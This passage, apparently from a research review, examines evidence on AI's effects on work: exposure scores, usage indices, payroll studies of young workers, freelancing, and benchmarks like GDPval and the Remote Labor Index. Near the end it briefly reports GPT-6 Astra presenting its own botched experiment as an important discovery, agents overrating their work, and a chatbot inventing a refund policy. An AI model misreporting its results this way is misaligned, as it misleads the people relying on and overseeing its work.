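| Tasks that need software count as | Calculation | Score | Average occupation, human raters | Average occupation, GPT-4 as rater |
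|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 / 20 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Half | (3 + 4) / 20 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Full | (3 + 8) / 20 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

Most later studies use the middle score, which counts these tasks at half because building the software takes further investment. The averages also give O\*NET's "core" tasks twice the weight of its "supplemental" ones, a difference left out of the example above. If ten of the manager's tasks were core, the weights would total 30, and her lowest score would be 6/30, or 0.20, if all three directly exposed tasks were core, and 3/30, or 0.10, if none were.

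Exposure estimates depend heavily on how software is treated. According to the human raters, 3% of American workers have more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone, but 49% do if all software-dependent tasks are counted. Much of that software was hypothetical in 2023. AI agents can now work with files and company systems, so the highest score is probably a better guide than the lowest to what AI can speed up today.

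A score of 0.55 means that AI could at least halve the time needed for 11 of the manager's tasks, not that it could do 55% of her work. If every task took equally long and AI exactly halved the time for those 11, she would save 27.5% of her hours. She could save more if AI cut the time by more than half, or less if the exposed tasks are the quick ones.

Individual ratings are also unreliable. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was directly exposed 81% of the time, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because each gave that rating to only about 15% of tasks. The correlation between their ratings was just 0.22. It was higher, at 0.65, for whether a task was exposed at all, and the two also agreed fairly well about whole occupations. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing broad groups of jobs than for deciding which of the manager's tasks to give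 to AI.

### What a score leaves open

Eloundou and colleagues state that they do not separate tasks in which AI would assist workers from those in which it would displace them. Suppose a manager takes an hour to write a recall letter. With AI, she might get a draft in a minute and spend 29 minutes checking it, or she might send the draft immediately because it needs no checking. Both count as at least halving the time, but the letter still depends on her judgment only in the first case.

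The raters, both people and GPT-4, had particular trouble with this distinction and tended to get "stuck" on tasks for which a rule or custom calls for human oversight, judgment or empathy, such as making decisions or counselling. Eloundou and colleagues add that it is hard to predict which tasks will need human oversight, especially once a model does a task as well as a person. The ratings are therefore least reliable for the tasks that matter most to whether AI complements or replaces judgment.

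Few of the raters had worked in the occupations they rated. Some were the researchers themselves, and others were people OpenAI paid to review its models' output. They knew what language models could do, but they probably knew much less about what a dairy manager has to check before sending a letter.

The scores also treat each task as separate, although tasks often depend on one another. The manager cannot send the recall letter until a laboratory confirms which batch is contaminated. If the test takes two days, writing the letter in ten minutes instead of an hour hardly speeds up the recall. Faster drafting could also create more work elsewhere. If she writes separate letters for shops, parents and hospitals, the company's lawyer has three letters to review, though the lawyer's own task has not changed. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis would largely fail if a list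 of tasks poorly describes how people do a job.

Tests that give AI whole assignments, such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, avoid some of this guesswork. So do records of what people already use AI for.

### Exposure measured from actual use

The AI company Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. Software sorts conversations by task and matches them to the occupations whose workers usually do those tasks. The resulting measure, "observed exposure", is the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude.

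In the newest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) compared observed exposure with theoretical ratings and workers' own estimates. It asked about 9,700 regular Claude users what share of their work AI could do by itself. Their estimates were mostly higher than observed exposure and lower than the theoretical ratings. Workers with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year. When asked what AI would never be able to do, people most often mentioned work that needs judgment and awareness of context.

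Experienced workers may know more about what their jobs require, or they may overrate their own importance. The sample is also unusual because about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

The index also divides conversations into "automation" and "augmentation". A conversation counts as automation when the user hands over a task with little further input, either in a single instruction ("translate this document") or through a series of small corrections ("make it more casual"). In its March report, Anthropic (2026) described augmentation as collaborative use in which AI complements the user's abilities. The trade publication PPC Land reported that augmentation made up 53% of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, in February 2026, up from 52% in November 2025. Businesses that build Claude into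 their own software delegate more, and Anthropic classified 77% of that use as automation in September 2025.

In experiments, "augmentation" means that a person does better with AI than without it. Anthropic uses the word for a style of conversation, whatever the result. If a manager gave Claude one instruction and got a better recall letter than she would have written alone, Anthropic would classify the task as automated. An hour-long discussion of the letter with Claude would count as augmentation, even if she ended up with a worse letter than she would have written herself.

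Neither of Anthropic's categories shows whether AI complements or replaces judgment. A manager might tell Claude to make a letter less alarming, read the new version and ask for one more change. Her only contribution would be knowing what the letter should achieve and noticing that it did not yet do so, but the index would probably classify the conversation as automation. The index also cannot record what happens after the conversation, when she might check the batch number or send the letter unread.

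How much people delegate also depends on the product they use. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool for delegating longer tasks, than in the chat and office products. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of work. The median chat that produced a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human instruction. If people move from chat to Claude Code, the same article can therefore involve far less human steering, even though the occupation's theoretical exposure hasn't changed.

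In Anthropic's survey, 57% of respondents said that AI had made their skills more valuable, and people with a higher share of automated sessions were more likely to say so. Delegating execution may free them to use their judgment. But people who are enthusiastic about AI may both delegate more and answer more positively, and workers' opinions of their own market value are poor evidence of what employers do.

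### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on employers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). (Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the customer-support study.) The paper uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure, using the middle score with GPT-4 as the rater.

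Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. Older workers show no comparable gap.

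Many accounts quote smaller numbers from earlier versions of the paper, which put the relative decline at 13% and then 16%. Those estimates adjusted for changes at each firm, while the new 19% figure does not, so comparing them exaggerates how much the decline has grown. Without that adjustment, the relative decline was 15% in July 2025 and has grown by 4 percentage points since.

Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. Young workers now leave or lose their jobs less often than in 2022, and the rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Base pay has hardly diverged between these occupations, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

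These results seem to conflict with the experiments, in which AI often helped weaker or newer workers most. But a tool can raise each beginner's output while lowering the demand for beginners. A company might hire more new support agents if AI makes them almost as good as experienced ones. It might also need fewer, because each one works faster, or none at all if experienced workers can give the same tasks directly to AI.

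Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with Anthropic's usage data. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automated use, or about 8 points lower with more recent usage data. Augmentative use had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but it was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40, by about 1 to 2 points.

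This finding is the closest the payroll evidence comes to showing that AI replaces some workers and complements others. But it relies on Anthropic's categories, so it shows that young people's employment fell in jobs where users tend to hand tasks to Claude. It doesn't show that human judgment had stopped improving the work in those jobs.

The researchers suspect that AI substitutes for codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and complements tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice. In the payroll data, entry-level jobs grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, and jobs for experienced workers grew faster in those that rely more on tacit knowledge. Only the second pattern remains statistically significant after adjusting for education. If employers were competing harder for experienced judgment, pay for it should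 also rise. Starting pay grew modestly faster for older recruits in exposed jobs, which is weak evidence of such competition, but pay for people who stayed in exposed jobs grew more slowly.

### Whether AI caused the gap

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides their exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations for their results, which they describe as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect. The table covers firms with records since 2018 and compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth.

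| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap, which kept widening after rates had peaked. Rates were a plausible explanation because they began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. However, the sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that make goods, so it may not fully reflect how higher rates affected office work.

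Education is a stronger alternative explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and the remainder is only borderline statistically significant. In the shorter sample, which begins in 2021, the gap shrinks from about 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. The pandemic may have disrupted recent graduates' education and made them less attractive to employers. Alternatively, AI may be particularly good at what people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data do not show which explanation is right. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so there are few jobs with similar shares of graduates to compare.

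The trends also began before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment grew much faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, a relative gain of about 13 points by mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The decline had erased the pandemic gain by about November 2022, then continued for another 17 points. The end of the pandemic boom is therefore unlikely to explain most of the recent fall, though other lasting changes that began around the same time could.

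Remote work could be one reason for weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs, since beginners who rarely meet colleagues may be harder to train. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll data, exposure still predicted a fall in young people's share of new hires.

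ADP's customers do not perfectly represent the economy either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a government survey, and the smaller figure is not statistically different from zero. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where the government survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. The evidence for a decline is therefore strongest in the kinds of office work that most of the experiments covered, and the 19% figure should not be applied to young American workers in general.

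Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment instead. Using another government survey, they compared recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with its level in earlier summers, and with unemployment among older graduates and young people without degrees. They found no significant rise in any of these comparisons, even when they also counted people who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployment.

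Both results can be true. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is not unemployed, but she still adds to the shortfall in exposed occupations. In the payroll sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss. Fairlie and Wu's finding makes a general crisis for graduates less likely, but it does not show that entry-level hiring in exposed occupations is healthy.

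### Firms that adopted AI and firms that did not

If AI is reducing entry-level hiring, the decline should be larger at firms that use it. Denmark has unusually good records for testing this. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed people in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. Their second survey, in late 2024, reached 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared changes in both between chatbot users and similar people who did not use chatbots.

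Chatbots had no detectable effect on pay or recorded hours. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%, and the result holds even for daily users and people who reported large productivity gains. The 2025 version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects above 1%.

These null results are less surprising than the experiments make them seem. Humlum and Vestergaard reported in 2025 that users saved only about 3% of their time on average. If employers passed on a third of that saving in higher pay, wages would rise by about 1%, which the current estimates cannot rule out. Pay could also stay the same while the work people are paid for changed. A journalist, for example, might earn as much for checking AI drafts as she used to earn for writing her own.

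There is some evidence that workers are moving from producing work to specifying and overseeing it. In the Danish survey, about 8% of chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote the tools had taken on new tasks because of them, compared with about 17% where employers did. These tasks included reviewing the quality of AI output, checking that it complied with rules, and fitting AI into existing procedures. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other work. Margondai and colleagues describe the move to specifying and overseeing work as "barely visible" in labour-market data. The survey suggests this is partly because the move can happen within a job without changing its title, hours or pay.

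Humlum and Vestergaard found that young people's employment fell in exposed Danish occupations, as in the United States. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. Hiring, departures and total pay did not differ either, even where employers also provided their own chatbots and training.

This is the strongest evidence against AI as the main cause, but it has two weaknesses. About 40% of workers had used chatbots for work even where employers offered no encouragement, tools or training, and employers that did offer them only about doubled that rate. The comparison is therefore between workplaces with more and less AI use, not between use and none. AI could also affect both kinds of workplace equally. A firm without AI might stop hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them soon, or because it is losing business to competitors that use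 AI.

The records also end in December 2024, before companies widely used agents that complete long tasks by themselves. But the end date can't fully explain the disagreement with the American study, because the gap in the payroll data was already large by then.

More recent French evidence shows a similar combination. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Departures have fallen too, and total employment at firms that report heavy AI use does not differ significantly from that at other firms. However, a firm could replace some junior posts with the same number of senior ones without changing its total employment.

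Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. Customers of an AI company are likely to be keener on AI than most firms, and managers may credit AI with decisions they made for other reasons. But their accounts of how employers are adjusting match the payroll data.

Anthropic has changed its own hiring too. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior posts make up a smaller share of its technical recruitment. By August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents produced, so people's attention now limits how much of the output the company can use. Hiring managers put more emphasis on autonomy and judgment, and less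 on technical knowledge of a field and the ability to carry out the work.

A company that sells AI is not typical, and managers may not hire the kind of people they say they look for. Their preference also makes more sense for setting an agent's goals than for checking its work. Someone who knows little about a field may still be good at deciding what an agent should achieve, but will find it harder to notice when a plausible result is wrong.

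### Freelance writing and the price of checking

Freelancers could feel the effects of AI sooner than employees, because a client can stop buying their work without dismissing anyone. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) reviews two studies of online freelance markets. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found that demand had fallen since ChatGPT became widely available, most sharply for writing, coding and image generation. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) reported that freelancers in more exposed occupations had lost contracts and earnings.

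Comparing different kinds of freelance work helps rule out a general slump in online freelancing, which would have reduced demand for all of them. It can't rule out a shock that mainly hit digital work, such as the end of the pandemic boom. Both studies cover the early years of ChatGPT, so they don't measure the effect of current models.

Experience did not protect freelancers as it seems to have protected employees. Rajpal reports that Hui and colleagues found that experienced, highly rated freelancers did no better than others, and possibly worse. One plausible reason is that a freelance job is usually a separate task with a written brief, much like the assignments in Noy and Zhang's experiment. An experienced employee knows the company's customers and its past mistakes, which a client may never explain to a freelancer.

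When a freelancer loses a contract to AI, the client may take over judging whether the text is good enough. A shop owner who once paid a freelancer to describe her products may now ask ChatGPT for descriptions, choose the version she likes and correct the prices herself. The result could be worse if the freelancer was better at judging what customers respond to.

Some clients hire freelancers to correct AI drafts. Drawing on interviews with freelancers, Rajpal argues that their work is shifting from producing work to checking it, and that clients pay less for checking. Translation changed similarly before ChatGPT, when agencies began paying translators less than their usual rate to fix machine drafts. But correcting a fluent, inaccurate draft can take more care than translating from scratch.

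The lower price does not prove that checking contributes less to the result. Rajpal cites experiments in which people paid less for AI-assisted work of the same quality because they thought it had taken less effort. Clients may also assume that almost anyone can correct a draft, especially if they can't see the errors.

Rajpal predicts in a position paper that even this work will shrink as models improve, leaving freelancers who spent years correcting drafts without their old craft or a new one. Cheaper text could also create more drafts to correct. But clients may well stop paying for correction once errors become rare, even if the remaining errors are as hard to find as before.

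## Claims of a lasting human advantage, and AI tested without a human

Clients and employers will have a reason to keep paying for human judgment if people remain better than AI at some part of the work. Several economists and AI researchers have argued that people will keep such an advantage, or at least that they still have one. The most direct test is to give AI whole assignments and compare its work with a professional's. In 2025 the professionals usually did better. By late 2026 AI matched or beat them on most assignments that end in a document or spreadsheet, but professionals still did better on more than half of a set of freelance projects that includes design, video and 3D modelling.

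### The arguments and who makes them

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), published well before ChatGPT, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that AI makes prediction cheaper, which should make judgment more valuable. By judgment they mean knowing how much each possible outcome matters. When a good gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, as cheaper flour increases the demand for yeast. Prediction and judgment are used together because a prediction is no use until someone decides what to do about it.

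David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that if a machine takes over a job's routine tasks, the work left to people requires more expertise, and if it takes over the expert tasks, the remaining work requires less. The same tool can therefore raise the value of expertise in one occupation and lower it in another. They don't name any task at which people will always be better, so their argument doesn't show that experts will keep an advantage if AI learns to do their most difficult tasks.

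Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if someone can quickly check the result, for example by running a program to see if it works. Writing a good research paper is open-ended. When they had AI agents do such research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. One likely reason for the gap is that developers can train a model on millions of attempts if a computer can score them, but not if an expert must judge each one. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and do not claim that the gap is permanent.

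Margondai and colleagues give the most specific list of human advantages. They say people are more reliable than AI over long tasks, better at unfamiliar problems, better at knowing when they are wrong, and able to learn from far fewer examples. But most of the tests they cite date from 2023 to 2025, and they note that the human lead has been shrinking on one test after another.

### Deciding when to act on a prediction

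A simple decision shows how cheap prediction can make judgment more valuable. Suppose an alarm at the dairy suggests that a batch of yoghurt may be contaminated, and the manager has to decide whether to recall it. Let *p* be the probability that the batch is contaminated. If it is, a recall brings a benefit *B* compared with doing nothing. If it isn't, the recall wastes an amount *C*. On average, a recall gains

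*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is more than zero when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). AI supplies *p*, and the manager supplies *B* and *C*.

For a batch going to hospitals, where contaminated yoghurt could kill someone, she might put *B* at $900,000 and *C* at $100,000. She should then recall the batch if the risk is above 100,000/1,000,000, or 10%. For a batch going to shops, she might put both at $100,000, which gives a threshold of 50%. The table shows the average gain from a recall at different levels of risk.

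| Risk of contamination | Hospital batch | Shop batch | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$80,000 | −$96,000 | Recall neither |
| 30% | +$200,000 | −$40,000 | Recall only the hospital batch |
| 100% | +$900,000 | +$100,000 | Recall both |

Without AI, the manager might know only that 2% of alarms are genuine. She would recall neither batch, even knowing how much worse contamination would be in a hospital. If AI can identify the alarms with a 30% risk, that knowledge becomes useful. Someone who couldn't tell the two batches apart would do best to recall both, for an average gain of $160,000. The manager recalls only the hospital batch and gains $200,000, so her judgment is worth $40,000.

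The last row shows a limit to the argument. If AI could predict with certainty whether a batch was contaminated, anyone could make the right decision without knowing *B* or *C*. In this example, better prediction makes judgment more valuable at first, but eventually makes it worthless. Real decisions usually have more than two options, so the manager may need judgment even when the prediction is certain. If she knew the batch was contaminated, she might still have to choose between a public recall and a call to the three hospitals that received it, and that choice would depend on how much each outcome matters.

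### When a model can work out what people want

The argument also assumes that only a person can supply *B* and *C*, but a model may be able to infer them from past decisions. Suppose the dairy's records show that the manager has always recalled hospital batches when the risk was 12% or more, and never when it was 8% or less. Her threshold must lie between those figures, so *B* is between about 7 times *C* (at 12%) and 11.5 times *C* (at 8%). The model needs only this ratio, not the sums of money, to recommend a decision on every hospital batch except those with a risk between 8% and 12%.

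AI can then predict the manager's judgment using little compute, and these predictions replace it in routine cases. Language models can already estimate some preferences fairly well. In the study of personal-care products, for example, their ratings were close to those of real consumers.

This inference can go wrong in several ways. If the manager has only ever faced risks of 1% and 90%, her decisions fit any threshold in between. If she tends to mistake a 5% risk for a 12% one, she will recall batches at 5%, and the model will count her mistake as a preference. Her decisions about yoghurt may also be a poor guide to the dairy's first recall of baby formula. Her judgment is therefore hardest to replace when a decision is new or when what she wants has changed. That leaves her much less to do than if she had to weigh the outcomes every time.

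### GDPval: assignments from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can produce the documents and files that professionals produce. OpenAI chose nine large sectors of the American economy and, within each, the computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. The 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, editors and financial analysts. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

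For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with the professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Style sometimes revealed the model, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Two experts agreed 71% of the time.

In September 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. This figure counts ties as well as wins, so a model that scored 50% could still have lost more often than it won. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, it would have won 40% and lost 50%.

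Claude Opus 4.1 owed part of its lead to appearance, such as the layout of its slides. GPT-5 was more accurate and did better than Claude on plain-text tasks, which are closer to what most writers do. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of the PDFs it made contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work and look at its pages as images, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of the professionals' early advantage therefore had little to do with judgment. The other models lost most often because they failed to follow instructions, which is a more serious fault.

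OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports the newest scores against professionals. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional in 84.9% of comparisons, Claude Opus 4.7 in 80.3%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 67.3%. The professional won 15.1% of comparisons against the best model, down from 52.4% seven months earlier.

In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) used a different measure, GDPval-AA, which ranks models by comparing them with one another. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 254 points more than GPT-5.5, which means it would win about four in five comparisons with GPT-5.5 if the ranking uses the standard Elo formula. GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore probably do better than GPT-5.5 against professionals too, but the ranking includes no professionals, so it can't show by how much.

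### The Remote Labor Index: projects that clients paid for

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures whether AI can complete a freelance project well enough for a client to accept it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI introduced it in October 2025. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the test contains 240 real projects from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

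Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects in which they rate the AI's version at least as good. The table's November figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and its July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% |
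| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The best score rose from 6 out of 240 projects to about 99 in 13 months. Better models explain only part of this rise, because by July the testers had also given agents up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the first one's work. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

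GPT-5.5's work was at least as good as a professional's in 84.9% of comparisons in GDPval but on only 6.3% of projects in the RLI. The most likely explanation is that the two tests cover different types of work. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation, while many RLI projects require the agent to operate design or video software and judge the result by eye.

One of the RLI projects also shows why someone may need to check AI's work closely. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive image made with a picture generator, but the 3D model that the image was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. These flaws were obvious in the model, but someone who looked only at the image might have accepted the work.

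The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge's average pass rate was roughly right for older models, which the testers had used to set it up. But it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people had passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. To judge these projects properly, an evaluator has to open the files in professional software and inspect them, which agents did badly. In mid-2026, people were still much better than AI at checking this kind of work. That may not be true of Fable 5.2, which is far better at doing the projects and so may be better at judging them.

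### What both tests leave out

In both tests, a person has already decided what the work should achieve. GDPval's tasks come with all the necessary context, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models do worse with less of it. They left out tasks that require talking to other people, confidential personal information or extensive unwritten knowledge. The RLI's projects come with a written brief and the client's files. Neither test requires an agent to discover that the client has asked for the wrong thing, or to persuade a nervous client to accept a better design.

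A person also does the final checking. An RLI score of 41.3% means that about two in five projects would be good enough, but a client couldn't tell from the score which ones. In the test, the evaluators find the failures, and the failures do no harm. A real client would have to inspect every project or risk using a bad one.

The research organisation Epoch AI has tried to include more of the surrounding work by giving models tasks that its own staff do, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and having them find the relevant context themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee, but that their work on every task would still have needed revision. In November, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable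 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard for employees.

These results come from one small organisation, and they probably understate how much of its work AI can do, because Epoch removes tasks from the test once AI can do them, leaving only those where AI still falls short. For example, when Fable 5.1 could make acceptable basic charts, Epoch removed that task and began to automate it.

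### Where the claimed advantages stand in late 2026

The claim about unfamiliar problems has held up least well. Margondai and colleagues rely on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge but cannot prepare for. In 2025 leading models scored under 5%, while people succeeded in 62% of recorded attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 95.0% in September 2026. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, which puts the player in an unfamiliar environment, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, with two changes to the way OpenAI ran it, and needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of the levels.

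The new abilities extend beyond puzzles to mathematical research. GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best result of 240. But proofs and puzzles can both be verified, so these successes are consistent with the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

Epoch's results support them more directly. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. For example, the models could suggest promising research projects but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. The RLI is harder to reconcile with the idea of a growing gap. The AI judge's failure showed that no computer can reliably score its projects, yet the best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year.

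One way to explain both results is to separate tasks whose output is hard to grade from tasks whose goals are hard to specify. An animation may be hard to judge, but the brief specifies what it should contain. When Epoch asks for a research plan, most of the task is deciding what would be worth finding out. AI is improving quickly at tasks that are hard to grade. The evidence for a lasting human lead is stronger for tasks whose goals are hard to specify, though it comes from few tests.

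People's reliability over long tasks is still an advantage, but a much smaller one. Margondai and colleagues cite a simulated software company in which the best agents completed about 30% of their tasks, and a comparison on AI research in which agents outperformed experts with two hours to work but did worse with 32. On the RLI, however, AI does not fail more often on projects that took people longer. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of simulated nine-hour workdays, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. If its chance of failing were the same each day, an agent with a 69.6% completion rate would finish a five-day week without a failed day only about 16% of the time (0.696⁵).

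Models have also become better at recognising their limits. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra made false claims about its own abilities in 4.2% of cases, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model that describes its abilities accurately can still miss its own mistakes. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced none. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first. The Center for AI Safety also found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, but adding another agent as a critic improved the results. Part of this human advantage may therefore disappear when developers have one agent check another.

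People still learn from far fewer examples than language models do. Margondai and colleagues note that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while language models train on at least a thousand times as many. At work, this matters most when someone has to learn a company's preferences from a few past cases. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, and the model still produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer made a simple one. Developers are working around the problem by giving models ways to retain information. GPT-6 Astra can keep notes during long coding sessions and search what it saw earlier, which may serve some of the functions of an employee's memory.

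The remaining weaknesses are becoming harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who helped run the BCG experiment, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He says its failures are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, and that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many. His impressions come from using the model rather than from a controlled test, but they fit Epoch's results, in which the output was often usable though not quite what the organisation needed.

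### Authority and accountability

All of these advantages depend on ability, so a better model could remove them. People also have authority (the right to decide) and accountability (they answer for what happens), neither of which depends on being better than AI at the task.

In the recall example, a model might predict perfectly how the manager would weigh a child's illness against the cost of a wasted batch. She and the dairy's owners would still be entitled to change their minds, and customers might object to how they weighed the two. A more accurate model can't settle a disagreement about whose interests should count for more. A model also can't take over a company's responsibility. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, including its chatbot's answers, so the airline had to pay for a refund policy the chatbot had invented.

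Developers also deliberately leave some decisions to people. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra makes sensible assumptions about routine details but waits for the user's answer when a decision has serious consequences. The user may be the right person to decide even when the model could better predict the results.

These roles could outlast any human advantage in ability, but they depend on laws and customs that people can change. Legislators could, for example, repeal a rule that protects lawyers' jobs by requiring a lawyer's signature. Kapoor and colleagues criticise those who treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and cite bans on legal advice from AI as an example of rules that can hold back progress.

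Authority and accountability also don't guarantee that a person's judgment improves the work. If the dairy manager signs every recall notice without reading it, she is still responsible for the notices, but they would be just as good without her. AI has replaced her judgment even though she has kept her job. Accountability helps only if it leads her to set better goals or check more carefully, and she needs time for both. Wilmers and colleagues report that staff at Anthropic, where agents produce more than employees can comfortably read, now build tools to show them what the agents are doing. An employee who relies on such a tool may be accountable for work she has never read.

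## Whether a person with AI beats the AI alone

In most experiments that made the comparison, a person working with AI did no better than the AI alone. People usually did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than whichever of the two was stronger alone, which is increasingly the AI. Several recent experiments did find that the pair did better than either one alone.

### What 370 comparisons found

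The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues statistically combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many tested several tools or outcomes, so the experiments provided 370 effects.

The table gives the averages in Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations.

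| Person with AI, compared with | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where the person was better | +0.46 |
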